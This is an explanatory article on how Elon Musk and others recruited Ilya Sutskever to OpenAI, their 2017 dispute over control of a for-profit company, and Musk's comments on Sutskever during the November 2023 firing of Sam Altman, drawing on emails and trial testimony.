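# Elon Musk's recruitment of Ilya Sutskever to OpenAI and his later views of him

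## How Sutskever was recruited from Google in 2015

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist whose research in the early 2010s helped make neural networks the main method of artificial intelligence. In December 2015 he left Google to help found OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory that later produced ChatGPT. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, also co-founded OpenAI and provided much of its early money. Musk has since said that hiring Sutskever was a hard fight with Google, that he won it himself, and that OpenAI's success depended on it. The evidence for these three claims is uneven, and most of it comes from emails of the time and testimony at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

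### Sutskever, Musk and Google before OpenAI

Sutskever trained at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked for decades on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many simple connections. In 2012 he, Hinton and another student, Alex Krizhevsky, built AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, and entered it in a yearly contest. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label on about 15% of the test images, compared with about 26% for the next best entry.

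According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), the Chinese company Baidu offered $12 million to Hinton and his two students, including Sutskever. Hinton decided to hold an auction, and Google, Microsoft, Baidu and the London start-up DeepMind took part. The three men stopped it at $44 million, while the price was still rising, because they wanted to work for Google. Sutskever had therefore already given up the chance of more money to work for an employer he preferred, three years before OpenAI asked him to do the same.

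Sutskever joined Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. There, he published a 2014 paper with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le on sequence-to-sequence learning. In their method, one network reads a sentence word by word and converts it into a fixed-length list of numbers, which a second network converts into a sentence in another language. The method also applies to other tasks that turn one sequence of symbols into another, and later language models developed from this line of work.

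Musk became interested in AI because he feared it. According to Metz and colleagues, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, told him over lunch that superintelligent machines could follow humans to Mars and destroy them there. Musk soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to its work. Google bought the company in 2014 for $650 million, which left Musk with a profit but no say in what DeepMind did. In July 2015, at Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley, he argued about AI beside a fire pit with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive and a friend of more than ten years, while other guests drew closer to listen. Page expected humans to merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence to compete until the best won. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a speciesist, meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Metz and colleagues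 interviewed two people who had attended the party, so the story may not rest on Musk's word alone.

Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, quotes Musk telling a jury in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist. The dates fit this account badly, because *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' messages, begins weeks before the party. Its first email, dated 25 May 2015, is to Musk from Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator (YC). Altman thought nobody could stop AI from arriving and that someone other than Google should get there first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", set up as some sort of nonprofit so that the technology would belong to the world. By 24 June he had sent a fuller plan, and Musk had answered "Agree on all". Page may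 have used the word before July, since he and Musk had often talked about AI late into the night, but the earliest written proposal in the archive is Altman's.

In the June plan, written before he or Musk had hired anyone, Altman wanted to start with seven to ten researchers and asked Musk to come by about once a month to talk to them. If Musk didn't have time even for that, Altman wrote, his public support would "probably be really helpful for recruiting".

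### Musk's account and how it has changed

Musk gave his fullest account on Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2023 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*). He called Sutskever "a good human, smart, good heart" and described a contest to recruit him, mostly between Hassabis and himself. He said Sutskever went back and forth about leaving Google before finally agreeing to join. Musk called this one of the toughest recruiting battles "we've ever had" and the linchpin of OpenAI's success, and said it ended his friendship with Page. Mollman (2023), in *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever*, prints the phrase as "I've ever had". The difference is small, but "we" could include Altman and Greg Brockman, the engineer who was the lab's other main organiser.

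Musk had already told the story in an interview with CNBC (2023) that May, also using the word "linchpin." He said Sutskever went back and forth several times, with someone talking him out of joining and Musk talking him back in. CNBC's unofficial transcript has a dash in place of the rival's name. Musk brought up the recruitment as part of a larger boast that OpenAI would not exist without him, and he did not connect it with the end of any friendship. He did mention that he had once been close to Page, and he called the speciesist remark the final straw.

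Musk has told the story at least twice more under oath. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes his pre-trial deposition of 26 September 2025, in which he said that Hassabis and the Google founders, Page and Sergey Brin, "did everything they could to keep Ilya". Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) reports that he testified at the trial the following April that Page and Brin had repeatedly tried to entice Sutskever to stay.

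In all of these versions, Google fought to keep Sutskever and Musk succeeded in recruiting him. Musk's opponent changes from Hassabis, to Hassabis and both of Google's founders, to the founders alone in the trial report. I would not call this a contradiction, because Musk said "mostly Demis" the first time he named anyone, which leaves room for others. All three men had reason to want Sutskever at Google, and a newspaper summary of seven hours of testimony leaves things out.

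The accounts conflict more seriously over when Musk's friendship with Page ended. In the deposition Musk said that Page stopped speaking to him when Sutskever finally chose OpenAI, which puts the break in December 2015. Metz and colleagues write that the two men stopped speaking soon after the July party, before the dinner with researchers from which OpenAI grew. They also write that both men attended a meeting on 14 August, the first of an ethics board that DeepMind's founders had demanded as a condition of the sale. Perhaps the friendship cooled in the summer and ended in the winter. Musk has attributed the break to the insult on some occasions and to the hire on others, and none of these accounts comes from Page.

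### The emails of November and December 2015

By late November the organisers were treating Sutskever as part of the group. *OpenAI Email Archives* includes a 20 November email in which Altman told Musk that the plan was for a board of Musk, Altman and Sutskever, with two outsiders added later. Two days later Brockman mentioned that he, Altman and Sutskever were thinking up new names for the lab, which was still called "YC AI".

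Sutskever's decision was still not settled on the morning of 11 December, the day of the public launch. Altman wrote to Musk that he had just heard DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day, and that its people were cornering researchers at NIPS, the field's main conference. He asked whether Musk objected to raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In his recorded reply, Musk did not address the money but asked, "Has Ilya come back with a solid yes?" He offered to phone anyone who seemed at all uncertain and said he had told his staff that this was his top priority at all hours. At 12:15, with the announcement due at 1:30 that afternoon, Altman answered that Sutskever was committed and had just given his word. Musk wrote back "awesome".

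These messages support much of Musk's story. Sutskever's decision was in doubt until the last two hours, and Musk cared more about it than about the pay of the whole founding team. Altman named DeepMind as the rival, which fits the version Musk told Fridman better than the one he told the jury, since neither Page nor Brin appears in that exchange.

The emails give less support to the idea that Musk closed the deal. He asked Altman for news and, on the final morning, offered to call people, but Altman's answer made a call to Sutskever unnecessary. Musk may well have phoned Sutskever in the preceding weeks, which an email archive would not show, but the evidence for those calls is Musk's memory.

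### Google's offer and OpenAI's pay

According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he had turned down $6 million a year from Google. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman trial week 3* (2026) describes the same sum as an offer to work for DeepMind. If that is right, it explains why Hassabis, in Musk's account, led the fight for Sutskever even though Sutskever did not work for him. Fortune (2024), like most accounts, places Sutskever at Google Brain. The reference to DeepMind may also be a mistake, because Google merged its two laboratories in 2023 under the name Google DeepMind, and people writing about 2015 now often confuse them.

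Sutskever did not earn OpenAI's standard salary. The offer letter that Brockman showed Musk on 22 November, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives*, gave a salary of $175,000, and a separate letter added 0.25% of each batch of YC companies for as long as the researcher stayed. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised every founding salary by $100,000, to $275,000, and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers. Brockman explained this to Musk in a February 2016 email about pay, which listed himself, Sutskever and Trevor Blackwell as "special cases" outside the scheme but gave no figures for them.

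In April 2018, Cade Metz reported in The New York Times that OpenAI had paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million for 2016, according to the lab's tax filing. Google's $6 million was about twenty-two times the standard founding salary, but roughly three times what OpenAI paid him. The threefold difference agrees with what Sutskever told Metz at the time, that he had turned down offers worth several times the amount he accepted.

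That is still a very large sum to refuse, and it was well above what rivals were offering his colleagues. In the same February email, Brockman noted that Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered another founder, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year, and that DeepMind had offered John Schulman $250,000. Brockman was also trying to hire Ian Goodfellow from Google, and worried about what would happen if Google started "throwing around the numbers they threw at Ilya". Because he wrote this within weeks of Google's bid, the evidence that it was unusually large does not rest only on trial testimony ten years later.

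### Who persuaded him

Brockman testified the week after Musk and credited himself with recruiting Sutskever. Local News Matters reported his testimony that Sutskever would commit to leaving Google and then "waver". Brockman said they talked several times and that he pressed Sutskever as the launch approached, until Sutskever texted him a yes at the last minute. This account closely fits the emails. A text to Brockman shortly before noon would explain why Altman wrote "just gave his word" at 12:15 and why Musk had to ask.

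Brockman was not a neutral witness. He was a defendant with a stake in OpenAI worth close to $30 billion, and Musk's importance to the founding was among the issues in dispute. Lopatto and Lawler (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, report that he also said Altman was around far more often than Musk in the early days. But his account of Sutskever's wavering matches Musk's, even though it would have helped his side to make the hire look easy without Musk, and the December emails were written before there was a lawsuit to influence them.

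At least some of the hesitation that Musk remembers overcoming was about Musk himself. Lopatto and Lawler report that during the recruitment, Sutskever texted Brockman that Musk might spend half a day a week with them. Sutskever worried that the work could become very stressful, and that it would be hard to stop because Musk would be "bankrolling it".

Sutskever clearly did not leave Google for money, and what he wrote soon afterwards suggests that he took the lab's purpose seriously. On 2 January 2016, after a critic told Musk that open-sourcing AI could make it more dangerous, Sutskever replied to the founders within the hour. He argued that the "open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. It did not oblige them to share the science for ever, though sharing it helped with recruitment in the short term. The reply shows that he had a worked-out view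 of what he had joined, but not who had persuaded him to join.

Musk's contribution is easier to see in the terms of the offer than in the persuading. On 22 November he told Brockman that a planned figure of $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. In February, when Brockman asked how far to go on salaries, Musk told him to go higher. A researcher giving up $6 million a year had to believe that the new lab would still exist in three years, and Musk's money and reputation were the best reason to believe it. Altman made much the same point on a podcast in September 2023, before any lawsuit, calling Musk "a talent magnet" who had been very helpful in the early days. Mollman's article includes both this remark and Musk's version.

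It seems that Musk made the offer believable and that Brockman and Altman did most of the documented persuading.

### Whether OpenAI's success depended on him

The founders were plainly counting on Sutskever in 2015, so Musk did not invent Sutskever's importance in hindsight. Musk asked about him by name on the day of the launch, and Altman had reserved one of three board seats for him.

Hiring Sutskever may not have been decisive. In February 2016 he argued that powerful ideas come from top people and that massive computing clusters, though well worth having, matter less, which is close to Musk's view of the hire. By July 2017 he had shifted, writing in an email that OpenAI later published that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year. He was blunter at the trial, where he told the judge that without funding "there is no big computer" and compared the gain from more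 computing to the difference between an ant and a cat. By that account, a brilliant chief scientist was one of several requirements, and Sutskever could not supply the most expensive one, computing power.

Musk seems to have thought in 2018 that having Sutskever was not enough for OpenAI to succeed. In December of that year, three years after Sutskever joined, Musk wrote to Altman and Brockman that OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was 0% without "a dramatic change in execution and resources". According to the email printed by PC Gamer, he added, "Not 1%." Five years later he told CNBC and Fridman that the hire was key to OpenAI's success. Both views can be true, since the hire could have been necessary without being enough, but he began describing it as the key only after OpenAI had succeeded and other people had found the money.

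## Working together and the 2017 dispute over control

For about eighteen months after the launch, Musk and Sutskever agreed on most things, and Musk usually took Sutskever's technical advice. In the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders began planning a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to control it. Sutskever nearly accepted his terms before objecting to them in writing. Musk ended the talks within minutes and left OpenAI five months later.

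### Openness and research in 2016

In his email of 2 January 2016 on what the "open" in OpenAI meant, Sutskever also considered the risk of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities grow too fast for anyone to correct its faults. He argued that if this can happen, and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. *OpenAI Email Archives* shows that Musk replied five minutes later with only the word "Yup".

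Musk's one-word reply is thin evidence that he had thought the policy through, but he approved it again in March. Brockman showed him a draft reply to a magazine's fact-checker, which said that OpenAI might later hold back a dangerous technology, and Musk answered "Sounds good".

In February Musk told Sutskever he was surprised that researchers were taking so long to work out how machines could learn concepts, which didn't sound "super hard" to him. He thought that linking many neural networks together was at least a key part of the answer. Sutskever replied the same morning that concepts were only one of several unsolved problems. Machines also had to learn without labelled examples, apply what they had learned to new tasks and keep learning throughout their lives, and they were still bad at language. Musk wanted a significant result within six to nine months. Sutskever promised a conventional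 one but said that anything field-altering would take longer. Nothing in the archive suggests that Musk, who was OpenAI's main donor, minded being corrected so bluntly.

Musk also used OpenAI's researchers for his own companies. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he asked in early 2017 for help with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and Sutskever, Brockman, Andrej Karpathy and another colleague spent significant time on it. Musk then hired Karpathy for Tesla. That June he wrote, "The OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me," in an email listed in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

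### Why the founders wanted a company

Sutskever argued for more computing power in an update to Musk on 12 June 2017. He wrote that a large cluster of machines used to only let a laboratory run more experiments at once, which was of little use, so a university could compete with Google. Engineers had recently learned to join hundreds of processors on a single experiment, making it a hundred times bigger without making it much slower. Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. The smallest cluster that could keep a laboratory competitive had therefore grown by a factor of ten to a hundred. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to make sure computing power was not a constraint.

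A month later, Sutskever wrote in an email, which OpenAI has published, that he wanted to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips used for training neural networks, to 5,000. This would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million a year to run them. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. He also saw reason to believe that less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Donors might pay for the extra processors, but they were unlikely to pay for anything close to $10 billion of hardware.

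Musk already doubted that a nonprofit could keep up. In December 2016 he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". He said something similar to Brockman in July 2017, and Brockman noted that he and Sutskever agreed. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat leading professionals at a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that this was "the triggering event" for the next step. Sutskever's 2026 testimony fits these messages. He said Musk did not object to a for-profit company but insisted on control and a majority of the economic interest, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026).

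### Shares and board seats

By Brockman's account, the talks went badly early on. He testified about a meeting that August at a mansion Musk had bought near San Francisco. Musk had offered Brockman and Sutskever a Tesla Model 3 each in July, as thanks for their work, and had just given them the cars. According to *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*, Brockman felt that Musk was "buttering us up". Sutskever had commissioned a painting of a Tesla as a present for Musk. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that when the others refused to give him control, Musk sat in silence for several minutes, said "I decline", stormed around the table, took the painting and asked when they would be leaving OpenAI.

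*'I thought he was going to hit me'* reports that Brockman also said Musk announced he would withhold funding. An email from later that August supports this part of his account. Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's family office, wrote that he had held off on the usual quarterly donation of $5 million, and Musk told him to keep withholding it.

In late August, Brockman and Sutskever explained their worries to Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, who sent him a summary on the 28th. They would give Musk more control if he gave the company more of his time, but not if he gave it less. They asked whether a board could overrule him if everyone else disagreed. Their one fixed condition was an "ironclad agreement" that nobody would have absolute control of AGI and that power would be spread more widely after the first two or three years. Brockman leaned towards splitting the shares equally. He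 pointed out that Sutskever had in a sense contributed millions by giving up what he could have earned at Google.

Seven minutes later, Musk called this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start a company of their own.

They kept negotiating. Messages between Zilis and Brockman on 4 September describe Musk as "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50–60%. Altman told the jury that Musk had first suggested 90% and later came down, but never below a majority, DW reported. The Verge's exhibit list also includes a September email from Birchall with a share table that he said Sutskever and Brockman were proposing. It gave Musk 51.20% and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman 11.01% each, with some shares set aside for employees. His co-founders probably proposed a majority for Musk because he would not discuss anything less. When they sent him a table for approval that month, he replied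 that they were "pushing too hard".

Sutskever suggested a board on which Musk would have three seats and the other founders one each. Musk wanted four, which would have turned a possible three-three tie into a four-three majority for him. On 13 September he wrote to Sutskever that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He imagined a board of twelve, or more likely sixteen, with his four appointees holding a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

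But his own rules made this change depend on him. Musk would have chosen four of the first seven directors, and a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could therefore block an appointment, so Musk could have kept the board small for as long as he liked. The same rule applied to removing directors, so he could not have forced out the other three founders.

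The mood had improved by then. Musk ended the email by praising the quality of the discussion and saying he had "a really good feeling about this". On a call that month, Sutskever said he would prefer a new company bound to OpenAI's mission, and Musk agreed. On 15 September, Birchall followed Musk's instructions and registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

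### The "Honest Thoughts" email

Five days later, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had both signed. They wrote that they had been about to make their final commitment the day before, when they realised they had withheld their main concerns for fear of losing Musk and Altman as partners.

They objected that Musk's terms conflicted with OpenAI's purpose, which was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, but the proposed company gave Musk himself a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They saw no good reason to accept this when they could design a company without that path.

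Musk had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they argued that even if he meant it, he might change his mind once the company made real progress. They did give one reason to doubt him, which was that he insisted on the title of chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, though he had said he hated being one. They also rejected his claim that their freedom to leave was their greatest power. They thought the company would matter far more than any individual near AGI, so a resignation would not restrain him much.

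Sutskever and Greg Brockman still wanted to work with Musk, and they offered to give up equity and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire. They also blamed themselves, admitting that the prospect of money in two or three years had kept them from pressing the issue of control.

The two had different doubts about Altman. They credited him with standing his ground on control when they had not, and called him a genuine counterbalance to Musk. But they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand his "cost function", a machine-learning term for the quantity a system tries to minimise. They asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, as his stated reasons kept changing, whether AGI was his main motivation, and how it connected to his political goals. Sutskever's distrust of Altman had much larger consequences in 2023.

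### Musk's answer and his side of the case

Musk replied nine minutes after Sutskever's email, according to the court copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. "This is the final straw," he wrote. He said Sutskever and his colleagues could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He would give no more money until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" funding their startup for free. Within the hour he added that his earlier terms were no longer on offer.

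The complaint about money had some basis. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (Ortutay, 2026). In his private notes from that autumn, Brockman recorded Musk saying that he had never expected to provide 70% of the cash. OpenAI published the notes to answer excerpts in Musk's court filings. They include the sentence "the true answer is that we want him out". Brockman also predicted that Musk would "correctly" say they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit company without him. Sutskever seems to have been more reluctant. He said that he could be happy in a nonprofit, and Brockman wrote that Sutskever felt they "morally should not be kicking elon out".

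Musk told the jury in 2026 that his control would have been temporary. He expected his majority to shrink as new investors came in, just as his stake in Tesla had shrunk to about 15%. Tesla is a weak example of temporary control, since Musk still runs it. *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle* reports that he said he wanted the majority because he was providing most of the capital and needed to make sure the company would "go in the right direction".

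Musk also accused the others of going back on an agreement and said they really wanted as many shares as possible, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). They had come close to agreeing, and they admitted in their email that they had not spoken their "full truth". But their objection can't have surprised him, because Zilis had passed on their condition about AGI three weeks earlier.

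Sutskever told the court that he had found Musk's ownership demand "aggressive" because Musk was already running several much larger companies. Musk had given no guarantee that his control of the board would diminish, according to *Ilya Sutskever says he was uncomfortable with Musk’s large ownership demand* (2026). Sutskever's objection about Musk's time matches Zilis's summary from 2017, so he did not invent it for the trial. In his email of 13 September, Musk promised quick change but included no rule that would force it, which supports Sutskever's account of the missing guarantee.

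Musk never attacks Sutskever's ability in the released messages, even at the worst moment of the dispute, but despite his high opinion of Sutskever he gave little weight to his objections. In February 2016 Musk had been willing to do "whatever it takes" to bring in top talent, yet by September 2017 he was ready to lose the scientist he had most wanted rather than keep discussing control. He still resented the dispute in 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* reports that he read part of Sutskever's email aloud in court and said his co-founders had not been entirely honest with him. He put much of the blame on Altman, who he believed had talked Sutskever and Brockman out of the deal. That is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because the two men also asked Altman pointed questions in the same email.

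### Tesla and Musk's departure

Within two days Sutskever and Brockman told Zilis that they would continue with the nonprofit. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted more assurance and asked through Zilis for two more board seats, a promise not to quit for some time and an agreement not to poach staff, but they never accepted these terms. That October he told a co-founder of Neuralink that he had no problem with Neuralink recruiting from OpenAI.

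Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, which could pay for the hardware. Sutskever did not want to depend on Tesla alone, and he later testified that absorbing OpenAI into another company would "kill a dream".

Sutskever still admired Musk after the dispute. On 1 January 2018 he sent Musk a thank-you note that called him the "most overwhelmingly competent person in the world" and credited him with pushing OpenAI to build its own hardware. Brockman sent a similar message the same day, and both men still needed Musk's money, so some of the praise may have been flattery. But in 2026, when he had nothing to gain from Musk, Sutskever told the court that when he was recruited he had considered Musk one of the most capable chief executives in the world. In September he had objected to how much power Musk would hold, which did not require him to doubt Musk's competence.

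OpenAI still had no settled way to pay for its computers. In mid-January, OpenAI says, Musk supported raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a public sale of a new cryptocurrency. By the end of the month he had rejected the idea. On 31 January he told Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He said he had a lot of respect for their abilities but was unhappy with how they had managed things. Early the next morning, he forwarded Sutskever and Brockman a long message from Karpathy, by then at Tesla, which argued for attaching OpenAI to Tesla. Musk endorsed the plan, though he thought even that had only a small chance of matching Google.

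Musk said goodbye to OpenAI's staff on 20 February 2018 and told them he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. But on 25 March Zilis reminded him that he was still technically on the board, and suggested a one-line email to Altman making his resignation effective from the day of the farewell.

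## The November 2023 board crisis and what Musk said of Sutskever

On 17 November 2023, more than five years after Musk left OpenAI, its board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, and Sutskever told Altman the news. Musk had no part in the decision. Over the next three weeks, he said publicly several times that he thought something had frightened Sutskever, whom he considered principled, and that it was probably a dangerous AI OpenAI had created. Sutskever's later testimony was that he had acted deliberately and thought he had to, largely as Musk had supposed, but that his complaint was about Altman's honesty.

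### The five days

The board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were independent directors. On the evening of Thursday 16 November, Sutskever texted Altman asking to talk at noon the next day. According to a post by Brockman that Mollman quotes, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman. Sutskever told Altman that the board was firing him and that the news would go out very soon.

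The directors wrote in OpenAI's announcement that day that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no details. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman then quit.

By Monday 20 November, more than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, as Hetzner and Ivanova reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (2023). The same day he posted, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," and said he had never intended to harm OpenAI.

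The board agreed to rehire Altman on 21 November. The next day Sutskever wrote that no sentence in any language could convey how happy he was, but he lost his board seat, and Toner and McCauley also left the board. Altman called Sutskever "a guiding light of the field" and said he had "zero ill will" towards him in a message to staff, which Altman and Taylor published in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. They were still discussing how Sutskever could continue to work at OpenAI.

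### What Musk said

Musk's first comments came on X the weekend after the firing. He wrote that because advanced AI is so powerful and risky, the public should know why the board felt it had to act so drastically. Another user suggested that there might be a "bombshell variable" the public didn't know about, and Musk answered, "Exactly." *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) quotes both posts.

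On Sunday 19 November, Musk said more about Sutskever. Benzinga's *Elon Musk 'Very Worried' About OpenAI Boardroom Battle* traces the exchange to Sutskever's 6 October post, which warned that people who value intelligence above all other human qualities would "have a bad time". Musk replied "Uh oh". When a Tesla enthusiast called it the scariest quote in a long time, Musk wrote that he was "very worried". He added that Sutskever "has a good moral compass and does not seek power", and would not have acted so drastically "unless he felt it was absolutely necessary". Sutskever's post came six weeks before the firing, so it was weak evidence about why he had acted.

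Late on Thursday 23 November, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who usually ridicules fears about AI, asked on X what Sutskever had seen. Musk replied a few hours later, "Something scared Ilya enough to want to fire Sam," and asked what it was. By then Sutskever had apologised and welcomed Altman back.

Musk spoke at greatest length on 29 November, when Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed him at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times business conference. According to the transcript in Rev's *DealBook Summit 2023 Elon Musk Interview* (2023), he said that Sutskever "really sweats it over questions of what is right". He argued that if Sutskever had felt strongly enough to fire Altman, the world should know the reason, and that if the reason was not serious, the board should resign.

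He then said he was "quite concerned that there's some dangerous element of AI that they've created". Sorkin suggested the word "discovered", and Musk agreed. When Sorkin asked whether he thought OpenAI had discovered something, Musk answered, "That'd be my guess." He was more cautious here than in his post about something having scared Sutskever.

On 8 December, Business Insider reported that Sutskever had become "invisible" at OpenAI. An X user who shared the article suggested that Sutskever join Tesla, and Musk replied, "or xAI", naming the AI company he had started that March. In *Elon Musk says Ilya Sutskever should jump ship for xAI or Tesla*, Mollman (2023) treats the reply as an invitation, though it was not a job offer.

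### The argument behind the statements

Musk reasoned roughly that Sutskever is principled and doesn't want power for himself, so he would not have helped to remove Altman unless he felt he had to. Musk inferred that something serious must have made Sutskever feel that way, that at an AI laboratory it was probably a dangerous AI, and that the public ought to know about it.

Musk told Sorkin that he had contacted Sutskever, who "doesn't want to talk to anyone", and that nobody else he had asked knew the reason. He was therefore reasoning almost entirely from what he knew of Sutskever's character. According to WIRED, even Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour.

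### Was Sutskever principled and unambitious?

The fullest evidence about Sutskever's motives is his testimony on 1 October 2025, when lawyers questioned him in Musk's lawsuit. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says that he talked to the three independent directors about Altman and that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page he wrote that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. He told Musk's lawyer that the action he had thought appropriate was "termination".

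Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not send it to Altman, who he felt would "find a way to make [the discussions with the directors] disappear". He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

Sutskever evidently believed he was dealing with serious misconduct, which supports what Musk said about his moral compass. The claim that he did not seek power also has some support, since the board gave Altman's job to Murati and not to him. But he was not impartial. In a part of the memo about a colleague named Jakub, he complained that Altman had undermined Sutskever himself. He told the lawyers that Altman had given him and Jakub conflicting accounts of how the company would be run.

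Sutskever also had a better sense of board politics than Musk's description suggests. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession.

Sutskever does not seem to have had a fixed plan, though. In October 2023 Toner published an article that, as he remembered it, praised Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI leaders. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her removal. If she had left then, he would have lost a director who voted with him a month later.

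Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever told the trial jury he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's dishonesty. But according to the deposition, he thought about the problem for a year and collected the screenshots once the directors asked for them. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* also says he spent the year thinking about his concerns. On either account, he did not act on impulse. His doubts dated back to at least 2017, when he and Brockman wrote that they could not fully trust Altman's judgement.

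### Did a drastic step need a frightening cause?

Musk inferred from the seriousness of Altman's removal that Sutskever had a very serious reason for it. That inference holds only if Sutskever knew how serious the removal was, and he seems not to have known. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him about a newspaper's claim that he had expected employees to cheer, Sutskever denied it but said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

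The other directors also misjudged the consequences of the firing. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review it, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the directors had expected the firing to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Directors need less reason to replace a manager than to risk the company's collapse, but Musk saw the chaos of that weekend and assumed that Sutskever had accepted it in advance.

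The suddenness of the dismissal was also misleading. From outside, it looked like a response to a recent event, such as a worrying laboratory result. By Sutskever's account, it came from an old complaint that there had been no earlier opportunity to act on.

### Had he seen something dangerous?

In the first week, outsiders had some reason to guess that safety was the cause. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to turn AI into products and how to limit harm to the public. Sutskever also co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping superintelligent AI under human control.

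On 23 November, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a new AI that could threaten humanity. After Reuters contacted the company, OpenAI acknowledged a project called Q* in an internal email. Some employees thought Q* might be a breakthrough towards AGI because it reportedly did very well on basic mathematics tests, which suggested an ability to reason. Musk's post that something had scared Sutskever came within about a day.

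Q* was the most specific candidate for a hidden discovery, but little evidence connected it to Sutskever's vote. A system that passes basic mathematics tests may be an important research result without being dangerous. Even if researchers did warn the board about Q*, that would not show that the directors fired Altman because of the warning.

Two people who knew the board's reasons said it had not fired Altman because of a disagreement over safety. Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch, replaced Murati as interim chief executive for the last days of the crisis and asked why the board had fired Altman before accepting the job. On 20 November, nine days before Musk's interview, Shear (2023) posted that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different". Toner later told The Wall Street Journal that the firing "wasn't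 about AI safety, it was about a lack of trust".

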